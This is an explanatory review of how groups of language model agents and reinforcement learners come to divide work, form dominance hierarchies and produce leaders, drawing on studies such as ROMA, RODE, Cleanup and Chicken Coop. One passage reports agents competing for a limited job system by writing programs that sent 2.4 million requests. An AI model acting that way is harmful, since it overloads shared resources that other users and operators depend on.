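# How groups of language model agents form roles, hierarchies and leaders

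## What roles, hierarchies and leaders mean in a group of language model agents

A language model agent is a language model that acts in steps, with instructions, a memory and often tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Developers run several agents together, for example to write software or to improve an answer by debating it. The developer usually decides which agent does what. Groups without a plan can still divide the work among themselves, or keep adopting one member's proposals.

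In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) put seven different language models into one chat and asked them to plan a fictional food delivery app with €50,000 and three months. Each agent's standing instructions were two lines giving its own nickname and those of the others, and no agent was appointed project manager. Two other models marked every message for traits such as small talk, agreement, leading and technical design, which gave each agent a behavioural profile. El Kandoussi compared the profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two agents show the same traits in the same proportions. The average pair scored 0.56 in the mixed, or heterogeneous, groups and 0.85 in homogeneous groups, made of eight copies of a single model.

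So the agents in the mixed groups behaved differently from one another. It is harder to tell whether they had roles or a leader, and that depends first on what is in an agent's context when it writes.

### What an agent reads before it writes

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p and returns an answer a without changing the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training. The harness turns a model into an agent. It is ordinary program code that assembles each prompt, calls the model, runs any tools and stores the results. An earlier message can affect the next one only if the harness puts some record of it back into the prompt.

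Suppose seven agents speak in turn. The first receives its instructions and the brief, and writes a message. The program running the agents copies that message into the second agent's prompt, then copies the first two messages into the third's, and so on. When the seventh agent writes, its prompt contains the messages from the other six. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the material an agent works with into the overall task, the agent's own part of it, and what the other agents supply.

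One agent can therefore affect another only by changing what appears in the other's prompt. The most obvious way is to send a chat message. Another is to change shared memory, a common store of facts or skills that every agent consults, which Han and colleagues call consensus memory. An entry there can influence agents that never saw the conversation behind it, and they warn that tampering with the store can make the whole system fail. An agent with tools can also edit a shared file that other agents will later read. The list of participants can matter too, since agents may defer to one labelled "senior architect" before it has written anything. The harness also affects what each agent reads, because it sets the speaking order and determines which messages to drop when the transcript outgrows the amount of text a model can take in at once.

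Agents that run on different models would give different answers even to an identical prompt. Copies of one model can diverge only because their prompts differ, for example in the agent's name or place in the speaking order, or because the model picks its words partly at random. A small early difference can grow, because every copy reads it once it is in the transcript. An agent whose first message happened to be about the budget may well keep writing about the budget.

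### Difference, usefulness, influence and obedience

An assigned role is a function that a designer gives to an agent, usually through a prompt such as "you are the tester". An emergent role is a stable, distinct pattern of behaviour that an agent develops through interaction without anyone assigning it. Role differentiation is the process by which members of a group come to behave in lastingly different ways. Van Duijn and colleagues treat the difference between assigned and emergent roles as a matter of degree, because systems with assigned roles regularly show behaviour their designers did not plan, and even the most open-ended simulation contains design choices. El Kandoussi's two-line prompt was one such choice. It assigned no roles, but deleting it raised the average similarity between agents to 0.89 and removed most of the differentiation.

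Four claims about such groups often run together, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that agents behave differently. It requires profiles that differ by more than chance would produce and that hold up over time, since some agent will talk the most in any single conversation. An emergent role also requires that the pattern arose through interaction. El Kandoussi also ran the agents alone, and only 4.2% of their messages showed any of the traits, against 64.3% in the groups. This supports the idea that the group matters, but less strongly than it appears, because an agent on its own has nobody to agree with or lead.

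Specialisation is useful only if it improves the group's results. To test this, an observer would have to grade the group's product, then swap the agents' tasks, such as designing the database and doing the budget, and check whether the grade falls. El Kandoussi did not grade the app plans, so the seven agents may all have been doing the same job in different styles.

An experimenter can show that an agent is influential by removing or altering its contributions, rerunning the conversation from that point, and checking whether the outcome changes more than when other agents' contributions are treated the same way. Talking a lot is poor evidence of influence. Agreement is also poor evidence, because agents may agree with an answer they would have reached alone, so it helps to record every agent's answer before the discussion starts. Similarly, when an annotator labels a message "leading",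 the label identifies an attempt to lead but doesn't show whether anyone followed.

Obedience is narrower than influence, because it requires one agent to give an instruction and another to carry it out. The evidence for it is strongest when the instruction contradicts what the second agent had just proposed. An agent can have great influence without being obeyed. For example, if it posts the first workable database design, all the others may build on that design even though it gave no orders. A coordinator can also be obeyed while having little influence of its own, as when everyone carries out tasks that it assigned but another agent devised.

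Both of these cases involve deference, which here means changing one's answer or action towards another agent's because of who that agent is or what it said. An experimenter can separate these two causes by keeping the messages the same and swapping the names on them. The word describes only an agent's output. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that terms such as "teamwork" and "discussion" have human connotations that a simulation may not warrant, and "deference" and "obedience" need the same care.

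Leaders also come in two kinds. For human groups, the textbook chapter *Leadership and Small Group Communication* distinguishes designated leaders, who are appointed or elected to an official position, from emergent leaders, who gain status by engaging with the group and its task until others turn to them as a resource. For agents, the corresponding terms are appointed leader, an agent that the designer or an election has put in charge of directing the others, and de facto leader, an unappointed agent whose contributions shape the outcome far more than the others' do. Han and colleagues describe hierarchical designs, in which a leader plans and followers execute, and equal-level designs, in which no agent ranks above another. Some systems nest one design inside the other or let roles change during a run. These terms describe the formal structure, and a de facto leader can appear in any of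 these designs, including a hierarchy in which another agent is the appointed leader.

### Ideas from the study of people and animals

Much of this vocabulary comes from sociology. In the 1950s the American social psychologist Robert Bales formally observed small groups in discussion and recorded their behaviour, much as El Kandoussi's coders later did with chat messages. Bales (1955) reported in *How People Interact in Conferences* that the average group had two leaders, an "idea man" and a "best-liked man". The most active member scored highest for ideas but was also the most disliked, and the second most active tended to be the most popular. Bales argued that someone who pushes hard on the task upsets people, which leaves room for someone else to ease the tension.

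Later researchers called this role differentiation, and Riedesel and Seem (1976), in *Establishing the Convergent Validity of Role and Leadership Differentiation Through Causal Modeling*, objected that the label covered two separate things. One is whether the same person ranks first for both ideas and popularity. The other is how far the two rankings diverge across the whole group. A group can have different people at the top of each ranking while its other members rank much the same on both. Using 86 discussion sessions among students, Riedesel and Seem estimated that the two measures were, if anything, negatively related, although the estimate depended on assumptions about measurement error. Studies of language model agents likewise need separate measurements to identify leaders and to identify roles.

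Bales described who leads, and expectation states theory is an attempt to explain why, in particular how perceived competence turns into influence. *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction* (Berger, Cohen and Zelditch, 1971) began from a collection of odd findings. In B-26 bomber crews, for instance, pilots swayed group decisions more than navigators did, and navigators more than gunners. This held even when the pilot was wrong, and even when the task was to make up a story from an ambiguous stimulus, which has nothing to do with flying.

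The theory applies to groups that share a task with better and worse answers, and whose members consider it legitimate to use each other's opinions. A member first notices that another differs from them in a characteristic that people value, such as rank, occupation or sex. People attach beliefs to that characteristic, some specific and some as broad as "is clever". The member then assumes that the higher-status person will also be better at the task, unless they already believe the two things are unrelated. Berger and colleagues call this last step the burden of proof process. A professor gains no advantage over a student on the basketball court, because people regard academic rank and athletic ability as independent. When a task is unfamiliar, people hold no such belief, so they assume the higher-status person will be better at it.

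The resulting expectations affect who gets asked for an opinion, who contributes, whose contributions win approval, and who gives way when two members disagree. These expectations also tend to confirm themselves. As Barkett (2026) explains in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, people who are expected to contribute more get more chances to speak and are judged more favourably, so they end up looking competent. The result is a status hierarchy, a ranking by perceived competence or respect that can be seen in who defers to whom.

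Berger and colleagues tested the theory on pairs of Air Force enlisted personnel. Each person believed, falsely, that the pair consisted of one enlisted member and one officer. They judged whether a rectangle contained more black or more white, a question designed to make either answer about equally likely, then learned their partner's choice and chose again. The experiment measured how often people kept their first choice after a disagreement. The theory predicted that those who thought their partner was an officer would do so less often. Barkett has since adapted the design to pairs of language models. The theory is practical to apply to such agents because all four behaviours leave traces in a chat log, although the expectation behind them can't be observed directly in either models or people.

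Biologists use a different sort of ranking for animals, the dominance hierarchy, which is built from pairwise contests and visible in who yields to whom over a resource. The Norwegian zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe described one among hens in 1922 and called it a "pecking order". In *The centennial of the pecking order*, Strauss, Curley and colleagues (2022) stress that dominance is a relationship between two animals in which the same one keeps winning and the other yields by default instead of escalating. They also recount that primatologists in the middle of the last century mistakenly used access to food or mates as a stand-in for dominance, then found that these were often poorly correlated with aggression. Counting messages to find which agent is in charge would be a similar shortcut.

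"Pecking order" is a poor term for most conversations between agents, because the agents have nothing to compete for. It fits better when they compete for something scarce, such as computing time or points in a game. When agents only talk, "prestige" is the closer term from animal behaviour. Strauss and colleagues describe it as influence that comes from knowledge or skill, without coercion.

An experiment with cichlid fish shows why rank should not be treated as a purely personal quality. *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies* (Chase and Lindquist, 2016) describes how researchers let isolated pairs of fish settle which was dominant, separated them for two weeks so that they would forget each other, and brought them back together. The same fish won in 94% of the pairs. When the researchers did this with groups of four, only 75% of the pairwise relationships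 came out the same way, and 73% of the groups formed a different hierarchy the second time. A fish's rank depended on its strength, but also on which other fish were present and the order of events. Experimenters can easily repeat the test with language model agents, because clearing the transcript and any stored memory completely erases the first meeting. If a different agent comes out on top each time, the group may produce leaders even though no agent in it is a natural leader.

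### Learning from reward and adapting through text

Two different kinds of system are called "agents", and a role means something different in each. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents train together in a shared environment, usually a game or simulation, and receive numerical rewards. Over many rounds, a learning algorithm adjusts each agent's parameters to make rewarded actions more likely. If one agent comes to gather while another guards, that division is stored in their parameters and persists after the game ends. Agents that adapt only through text have fixed parameters while they interact, so any role they take on is stored in the transcript or memory store. Deleting that record removes the role, while giving it to a new copy of the same model can let the copy continue in the role.

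Agents that learn their roles from reward can work well with the partners they trained with but poorly with others. In a 2025 study by Agashe and colleagues, which van Duijn and colleagues review, agents played Hanabi, a cooperative card game that depends on working out what a partner knows. Agents trained by reinforcement learning scored almost perfectly, while the best language model agent, built on the now old GPT-4-turbo, reached about half the maximum score. The reinforcement learning agents played much worse with partners they had not met in training. The language model agents did no worse with unfamiliar partners, since they had never adapted to a particular one.

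The origin of a pattern is also easier to identify among reinforcement learners that start from scratch than among language models. These learners have no training text to draw on, so a pecking order among them must come from the environment, the rewards and the learning process. A language model has been trained on many descriptions of meetings, managers and juniors before it joins a group. When several such models settle on a norm, it can be unclear whether the norm arose from their interaction or was recalled from the training text, as van Duijn and colleagues point out. The two kinds of system overlap, because developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, typically one model at a time before it joins a group, and some harnesses later adjust the parameters from experience.

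Three questions therefore arise about any group like the seven agents planning their delivery app. Does a lasting division of labour or a de facto leader form, beyond what chance would produce? If so, is the cause the models' own habits, the reward, the speaking order or a title in a prompt? Can someone with only the logs detect the division of labour or the leader, preferably while the group is still running?

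## How reinforcement learning produces roles and pecking orders

Reinforcement learners that start from scratch show most clearly how roles can form through interaction alone. Each learner has a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into a probability for every available action. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights (also called parameters).

### How identical learners come apart

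The smallest example is the XOR game. Two players each choose left or right, and both earn 1 point if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Suppose the players have separate networks and start out almost undecided, but random starting weights make the first player go left 52% of the time. The second player then earns 0.52 points on average by going right and 0.48 by going left. The learning algorithm reinforces the slightly better choice, so the second player starts to go right more often. The first player now earns more points by going left. These changes reinforce each other until the first player always goes left and the second always goes right.

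Neither player was better suited to its side. If the first had started at 48%, their sides would probably have been reversed. The process requires a small difference to amplify and a reward under which, when one player moves in one direction, the other gains by moving in the opposite direction.

Because the outcome depends on chance, separate groups can settle on incompatible conventions. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which two agents score +1 for choosing the same side and −1 for different sides. One pair may learn to go left and another to go right. Each pair plays perfectly together, but an agent from one pair scores −1 every round with an agent from the other. This is one reason trained agents can do badly with unfamiliar partners, as they did in Hanabi.

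### What shared weights do

Developers often train a whole group on one network, since this takes less computation and every agent's experience improves all the others. In the XOR game, however, sharing a network prevents the players from reliably choosing different actions. Two copies of a deterministic policy that observe the same thing take the same action and score zero, however long they train. The best a shared policy can do is choose at random with even odds, which succeeds half the time. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) reports about this result for standard methods and traces the problem to a 1980 proof by the computer scientist Dana Angluin that identical, anonymous processors cannot break such a symmetry deterministically.

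The agents need some way to be told apart, usually an ID number in each agent's observation, so that one network can act differently as player 1 and as player 2. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that when the ID numbers were removed, the agents' policies became fully symmetric and the group failed to coordinate.

Patil and colleagues ranked agents by random numbers. At every step, each agent draws a number that all the others can see, then ignores any teammate with a lower number. The agent with the highest number therefore considers only the task, while the agent with the lowest also takes every teammate into account. This method solved the two-player XOR game every time, but a version trained with two players and three actions did not work with three players. Agents that had only ordinary random noise inside the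 network, without the shared numbers, won none of their simulated battles. The ranking lasts for a single step, so it is closer to a turn order than to a role.

Differences in what agents observe may also be enough to give them different roles. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) found that agents with identical networks could head for different goals once they could sense one another.

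Even then, one network has to learn every role. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how agents in different situations send the network conflicting learning signals, which can make cooperation collapse. Sharing may still help at first. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model had two assigned roles, searching for information and writing the answer. The training changed only adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to a frozen model. A single shared adapter did slightly better early in training, but two separate adapters overtook it as the roles diverged, and their lead kept growing.

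### ROMA and RODE

In 2020 researchers proposed two methods intended to combine shared learning with specialisation, and tested both on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controlled each unit on one side and saw only part of the map.

The first came from Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *ROMA*. At each step, a network called the role encoder takes an agent's current observation, such as its position and health, and returns the mean and spread of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. ROMA draws the agent's role from that distribution. The role is a list of three numbers, with no name or job description. A second network, the role decoder, turns those numbers into weights for the agent's own policy network, which scores the available actions. All agents share the encoder and decoder, so they learn from one another's experience, but agents with different roles have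 different policy weights. During training, another network combines the agents' scores into an estimate of the team's future reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the whole system to reduce the error in that estimate.

ROMA has two additional training objectives to keep the roles from changing at every step and from being the same for every agent.

One of them favours roles that can be identified from an agent's behaviour. It maximises *I*(τ; ρ | *o*), the information that an agent's history of observations and actions, τ, carries about its role, ρ, beyond what the current observation, *o*, provides. This quantity is hard to calculate, so another network predicts the role from the history, and ROMA penalises any difference between the prediction and the encoder's distribution. Roles that change erratically from step to step are hard to predict, so the penalty makes roles more stable.

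The other objective favours specialisation. For each pair of agents, ROMA measures how well the first agent's role fits the second agent's behaviour, and adds a learned score for how differently the two behave. The sum must reach a fixed threshold, so any two agents must either have similar roles or behave differently. Without the difference score, every agent would end up with the same role. A further term keeps the difference scores low for as many pairs as possible, because ROMA could otherwise treat every agent as unique.

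On a map with ten marines against eleven, the roles first grouped the agents by position, which helped them form an arc around the enemy. Later the roles grouped them by health, and the healthiest marines moved forward to draw fire. On a harder map, the team had one medical unit, two heavy infantry and seven marines. The medical unit's role became distinct by about six million training steps, around the time the team began to win. The roles of the heavy infantry and marines separated later, and the win rate rose again. The same system without the two extra objectives never won on that map. The specialisation objective contributed more to performance, while the identifiability objective mainly made training more stable.

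ROMA's title calls these roles emergent, and nobody told a particular unit what to do. But the designers rewarded specialisation, so the result is poor evidence that team reward alone would have produced it. Some roles were also temporary, since a marine lost the forward position once it was hurt. On the harder map, the roles followed unit types that the game had already fixed.

*RODE* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) instead builds roles by grouping actions. A network first learns to represent each action by predicting the observation and reward that will follow it. After 50,000 steps, a clustering algorithm groups actions with similar effects, and each group becomes a role. On one map, where six units faced 24 identical enemies, the groups were attacking, moving towards the enemy and moving away. A role selector then gives every agent a role for a few steps at a time. Until the next selection,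 the agent can use only the actions in that group, whereas a role in ROMA changes how an agent evaluates all its actions.

RODE did better than its competitors, including ROMA, on ten of the 14 standard maps, among them all nine of the harder ones. On the easy maps, it usually learned more slowly. Its advantage came mostly from grouping actions by effect. With random groups, it did no better than a standard method without roles. The designer still had to decide how many groups to form. Zeng, Peng and Li (2023), in *Effective and Stable Role-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration by Structural Information Principles*, point out that RODE's performance depended heavily on such settings. They replaced the clustering step with one that finds the groups without manual tuning.

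### When a division of labour pays

Both methods assume that specialisation helps. Amir and colleagues worked out when it does by comparing the best reward a team can earn if its members can divide their effort differently, *R*<sub>het</sub>, with the best it can earn if all must divide it the same way, *R*<sub>hom</sub>. The gain from differentiation is Δ*R* = *R*<sub>het</sub> − *R*<sub>hom</sub>.

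Suppose two agents have one unit of effort each and two rooms to search. One thorough searcher is enough for a room, so a room's score is the larger of the two efforts spent on it. Both rooms must be searched, so the team's reward is the lower of the two scores. If each agent spends half its effort in each room, both rooms score ½ and the reward is ½. If each agent takes one room, the reward is 1, so the gain Δ*R* is ½. With *M* rooms and *M* agents, the gain is (*M* − 1)/*M*.

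Now suppose that searching a room takes two agents working together, so that the room's score is the smaller of their two efforts. The team then gains nothing from differentiation. In general, differentiation can help when concentrating the same total effort in fewer agents raises the score, but not when spreading it more evenly does. Amir and colleagues proved this and then trained agents in simulated navigation, tag and football, where the gains appeared under the reward rules the theory predicted. The theory describes the best possible teams, though, and training may not produce them.

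Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, studied bottlenecks instead, using Overcooked, a game where two cooks prepare and deliver soup. The cooks can be generalists, each making whole soups, or specialists, with one perhaps loading the pot while the other serves. Generalists do well if they can work in parallel without getting in each other's way. If there is only one pot, and using it takes 40% of the time needed for a soup, a second generalist speeds up only the other 60% of the work. The time per soup falls to 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7 of what it was, a speed-up of about 1.4. With two pots the speed-up is 2, so there is less reason to specialise.

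Mieczkowski and colleagues trained pairs of agents in 3,200 different kitchens. In about 75% of the runs they analysed, the two agents mostly did different jobs. Specialisation was less common where the predicted speed-up was higher (the correlation was −0.49, and −0.67 in a smaller experiment with kitchens of equal size). But agents in larger environments tended to specialise even where generalists would have been more efficient, probably because a specialist has less to learn. A stable division of labour may therefore be the easiest arrangement to learn even when it isn't the best.

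Competition can also lead learners to specialise. In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026), competing learners that forecast cryptocurrency data scored 0.76 on an index of specialisation, compared with 0.18 or less for three standard multi-agent methods. Across all the paper's datasets, diverse populations did 26.5% better than uniform ones.

### Small language models in three games

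Most of these experiments used small networks built for a single game. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to groups of language models with roughly two to four billion parameters each.

One of their games was Cleanup, in which seven agents share a river and an orchard. Dirt builds up in the river, and apples grow only while the dirt stays below a threshold. Agents earn reward for eating apples but not for cleaning. Before training, a four-billion-parameter model with basic movement commands fired its cleaning beam in 95.8% of its decisions but never turned to face the dirt first, and the team ate no apples.

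Mao and Perrault replaced the basic commands with a short menu of currently possible actions, such as "clean dirt" at a given spot, and gave each agent a private adapter. The training procedure runs several games, compares each game's team total with the average, and makes every agent's choices in the better games more likely. All agents receive the same credit, so a cleaner benefits from apples that others eat. Normally cleaners lose out, which makes Cleanup a dilemma that earlier researchers had to address. For example, in *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) let agents learn how much of their reward to give to others, and treated these sharing patterns as roles.

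The trained team ate about 93 apples per game. Three agents had become eaters with nearly equal shares, three had become cleaners that ate nothing, and one, which Mao and Perrault describe as a helper, barely moved. No prompt contained a role label. When all seven agents used one shared adapter, the average fell to 0.1 apples. The total occasionally jumped during training when every agent happened to do something useful, but then fell because none was doing the other job.

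Private adapters alone did not produce different roles. When agents with private adapters wrote out their actions freely instead of choosing from the menu, they ate about 60 apples on average, but all seven were eaters. The menu apparently made it easier for each agent to settle into one kind of work. The split into three eaters, three cleaners and a helper comes from a single training run, so other runs may divide the work differently.

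In Overcooked, the same method produced a high reward without teamwork. In a kitchen layout called Asymmetric Advantages, the trained pair delivered 6.8 soups per game. One agent used about 69% of its choices to load onions and also handled the later steps, while the other chose to wait 72% of the time. They never passed anything to each other. Mao and Perrault then put each agent in the kitchen alone. One delivered four soups and the other two, so both had learned the whole job. Together they delivered more than the better cook did alone, so the second agent may have contributed a little, but neither depended on the other. An observer who looked only for lasting differences in behaviour would have found two roles, a worker and an idler.

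In a second layout, Forced Coordination, the ingredients are on one side of the counter and the pots and serving window are on the other, so no cook can finish a soup alone. Each agent alone therefore delivered none, while the trained pair delivered about 7.6. The pair's deliveries are evidence of teamwork because every soup required a hand-off.

In Commons Harvest, by contrast, the reward understated the effect of training. Seven agents eat apples from six patches, and a patch dies once its last apple is gone. Training raised the harvest only from about 77 apples to 98, but the untrained agents had destroyed all six patches by about step 200 of 400, while the trained group still had about 2.5 alive at the end. In the trained group, roughly two agents harvested while the others waited. A shared adapter did almost as well as private ones, with 90 apples against 96, which fits the idea that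 sharing hurts mainly when agents need different roles.

### A pecking order among six learners

The agents in those three games shared a reward. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied agents that compete, in a game they call Chicken Coop. Six agents form random pairs in each episode, and every pair plays one round of Chicken. Each player chooses hawk, which means fighting for the prize, or dove, which means yielding. These are the points a player receives:

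| Player's choice | Opponent plays dove | Opponent plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | 0 | −2 |
| Hawk | 5 | −10 |

Each agent has its own network and observes only its opponent's index number, from 0 to 5. Its only memory of earlier rounds is what training has stored in its weights.

With these payoffs, two players can't remain equals for long. Let *p* be the probability that the opponent plays hawk. Playing hawk then earns 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 5 − 15*p* on average, and playing dove earns −2*p*. These are equal when *p* = 5/13, or about 38%. If both players choose hawk at that rate, neither can do better by changing, and each earns −10/13, or about −0.77. But if one player drifts up to 40%, the other earns −1 from hawk and −0.8 from dove, so it learns to yield more. That makes hawk a better choice for the first player, which learns to fight more. As in the XOR game, the difference grows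 until one always fights and the other always yields.

A settled pair earns 5 and −2, an average of 1.5. If both players instead play hawk with the same probability in each round, they earn at most about 0.17 each, at a probability of 3/26. Taking turns would also average 1.5, but an agent that observes only an index number can't tell whose turn it is.

The subordinate in a settled pair scores −2, less than the −0.77 it would get in the balanced state. It still yields, because fighting an opponent that always plays hawk would lose it 10 points. In a full ranking of six agents, an agent that dominates *k* of its five opponents averages (7*k* − 10)/5 points per round, from 5 at the top to −2 at the bottom. Only the lowest agent does worse than it would in the balanced state.

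Rachum and colleagues define an agent's aggressiveness as the share of rounds in which it plays hawk. One agent dominates another if, in the rounds they play against each other, its aggressiveness is more than 0.55 higher. Hawk rates of 90% and 20% would count as dominance, for example, but 70% and 30% would not. A hierarchy of six agents consists of 15 such relationships.

Each of 300 separately trained populations of six agents settled firmly into a hierarchy. There were 248 different hierarchies, and the most common occurred in only three populations. Agent 2 might be at the top of one population and at the bottom of another, although all the agents began with the same learning algorithm and the same abilities.

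Only 17 of the 248 hierarchies contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If independent coin tosses had settled the fifteen pairs' contests, nearly all the hierarchies would have had cycles, because only 6! = 720 of the 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible outcomes, about 2.2%, are free of them. An agent's contests must therefore affect one another. A plausible reason is that one network handles all five opponents, so learning to play hawk against one of them also makes hawk more likely against the rest. Which agent takes which rank, however, seems to be random. Drawing 300 times at random from the 720 cycle-free orders would give about 245 different ones on average, close to the number that appeared.

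Rachum and colleagues also tested whether agents need to recognise each other. They replaced the opponent's index number with a random one in a growing share of episodes, and trained ten populations at each level. The gaps in aggressiveness within pairs shrank as agents could identify their opponents less reliably. Some difference could in theory survive without recognition, because a group of two constant hawks and four constant doves would be stable with these payoffs. But the two hawks would fight every time they met, and the doves would have no order among themselves, so a complete pecking order requires agents to treat different opponents differently.

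In a final experiment, untrained newcomers replaced some members of a settled population and took over their index numbers. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, a median of 80% of the relationships among the newcomers matched the original hierarchy, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The experienced agents kept playing hawk against the numbers they used to dominate and dove against the numbers they used to yield to. A newcomer with a formerly high-ranking number therefore met less resistance from them and presumably learned to fight in general, including against other newcomers. Because newcomers can inherit the ranks of the agents they replace, a hierarchy can outlast most of its original members.

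The hierarchies resemble those of animals in some ways. Like hens, the agents tend to keep their rank once they have it. In populations of 12 agents, as in groups of 12 male mice, cycles were least likely to involve the top and bottom ranks. The comparison with mice is weak evidence, because Rachum and colleagues chose the learning rate that made the agents most similar to the mice. They also used only one learning algorithm. In early trials with higher learning rates, the agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another.

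Chicken Coop shows that a stable ranking need not reflect any difference in ability. This is another reason to rerun a group, as the researchers did with the fish.

### Why prompted language models may behave differently

These roles develop through rewards that change an agent's weights over many rounds. Chicken Coop agents played 512 episodes between updates. A prompted language model has fixed weights and usually receives no points for giving way, so a small difference between such agents can grow only through the transcript. The instability of the balanced state in Chicken is therefore not enough to explain a pecking order that appears within one conversation.

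Any Chicken Coop agent can end up in any rank because new agents have no associations with index numbers. A language model has already learned associations with names and job titles, so the same label could give the same agent an advantage in every run.

Identical language models can also keep behaving the same way where separate learners would come to behave differently. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes tests of agents at temperature 0, which removes the randomness from a model's choice of words. When a task required agents with identical descriptions to do different things, they succeeded only 0.7% of the time. Adding a single distinguishing label to the prompt fixed this. When the task only required them to agree on one target, identical agents succeeded every time.

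Some systems fall between the two cases. In *LangMARL* (2026), agents learn from written criticism instead of numerical gradients. Two agents had each been solving whole coding problems, but over five rounds of training, one became a programmer and the other a reviewer.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train groups of up to nine language model agents that share all their weights and one collective reward. One of them, the "CEO" agent, decides how many others to hire and writes each one's role description. By contrast, the prompts of the seven agents that shared an adapter in Cleanup assigned no roles. In software projects, the share of hires with a lead role rose from about 1% to 11% during training. The CEO agent appointed these leaders in their prompts, but no human had told it to create that layer of management.

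## How language model agents divide work when no one assigns it

In Cleanup, agents became cleaners or eaters through training. Copies of a prompted language model can't diverge this way, so a division of labour between them has to start from some other difference. The agents may run on different models, speak in a set order, have different names or personas, or carry different records of past work in their prompts. Without such a difference, they tend to make the same choices even when the group needs them to choose differently.

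### Agents with nothing to tell them apart

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several cases involving its own Claude models. In one, 30 agents on the same model came online together to build a game, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another group, each agent was told to create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself, although they could have talked to each other first.

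Such conformity does more harm when agents share a limited resource. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system that could handle only a few at a time, and they had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

A language model picks its words partly at random, but this is a poor way to divide work. *Theory of Scene* gives a proof. Suppose two identical agents choose at the same moment among eight targets, and each target needs exactly one agent. If both agents choose with the same probabilities, they collide least often when they favour no target, and even then they collide one time in eight. To clear all eight targets in four steps, they must avoid a collision with eight targets left, then with six, four and two. Their chance of doing so is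 at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%. Actual agents did worse, because they favoured the same targets. With identical descriptions and plenty of randomness, pairs cleared all eight in only 11.3% of trials, even though they had ten steps.

Those agents acted simultaneously and could not communicate. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied agents that took turns and could read each other's messages. A single model played a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer, which worked together to solve competition mathematics problems. The Planner's instructions forbade it to compute or state an answer. Yang and colleagues then deleted all the role instructions and told each agent only that it was one of three solving the problem together and should continue the work. The order of turns and the limit on model calls stayed the same.

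They ran both versions with three different models. All three agents gave their own final answer in at most 12% of first rounds when they had roles, and in at least 85% when they did not. Most of the change came from the agent in the Planner's position. With Google's gemma-4, for example, that agent never gave an answer when it had the role and gave one 98% of the time when it did not. Without roles, the agent in the Executor's position then largely repeated the same calculations. Part of this effect comes from the wording, because the prompt without roles asked every agent for its current best answer. Still, taking turns and reading each other's messages was not enough to make the agents split the work.

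Despite the duplication, the first answer was equally accurate with and without roles on gemma-4, about equally accurate on Llama-3.3, and five percentage points more accurate without roles on gpt-oss. The same model played all three parts, so a separate Planner gave the team no new ability. Yang and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss may have gained from solving each problem several times because its answers vary more, but they did not test this.

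Roles did affect what happened after a wrong first answer. A team could submit an answer only if its third agent approved it. An evaluator that knew the solution then either passed the answer or failed it and gave a hint. In teams with roles, the third agent was the Reviewer, and it often withheld approval. On gemma-4, these teams submitted an average of 1.27 answers for each problem they had first got wrong, and eventually solved 22% of those problems. Teams without roles submitted an average of 3.20 and solved 61%. In a follow-up on 400 problems, Yang and colleagues kept the role prompts but submitted the team's answer in every round, whatever the Reviewer decided. The team then solved 61% of the problems it had first got wrong, up from 20%. This was a single run with one model, but it suggests that the Reviewer affected results mainly through its power to hold back an answer.

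Yang and colleagues also tried to enforce the division of labour with a message format that gave the Planner nowhere to write an answer. The Planner stopped answering but could still do the calculations. A model that judged a sample of these rounds found no real division of labour in 7% to 19% of them. Between 8% and 17% of the runs never finished, because agents kept producing messages that broke the format.

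### Different models in one conversation

Mixing models is the simplest way to make agents differ. El Kandoussi's study of the food delivery app is the most direct test, with 208 runs under 12 conditions and 13,786 coded messages. Agents' profiles were less similar in mixed groups (0.56) than in single-model groups (0.85), a gap much too large to be chance. El Kandoussi concludes that the profiles emerge from interaction and are not defaults of the models. But the gap could also arise if each model has fixed conversational habits that appear only when it talks with other agents.

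Being in a group changes what the models write, but the runs with isolated agents don't establish whether it caused the differences between the models. The judges counted a message as leading or agreeing only if it named another agent, so both traits were almost certain to disappear in isolation. Technical design is a better test, because the label only required a message to name two technologies, which an agent can easily do alone. The share of messages with this trait fell from 39% in groups to 4% in isolation.

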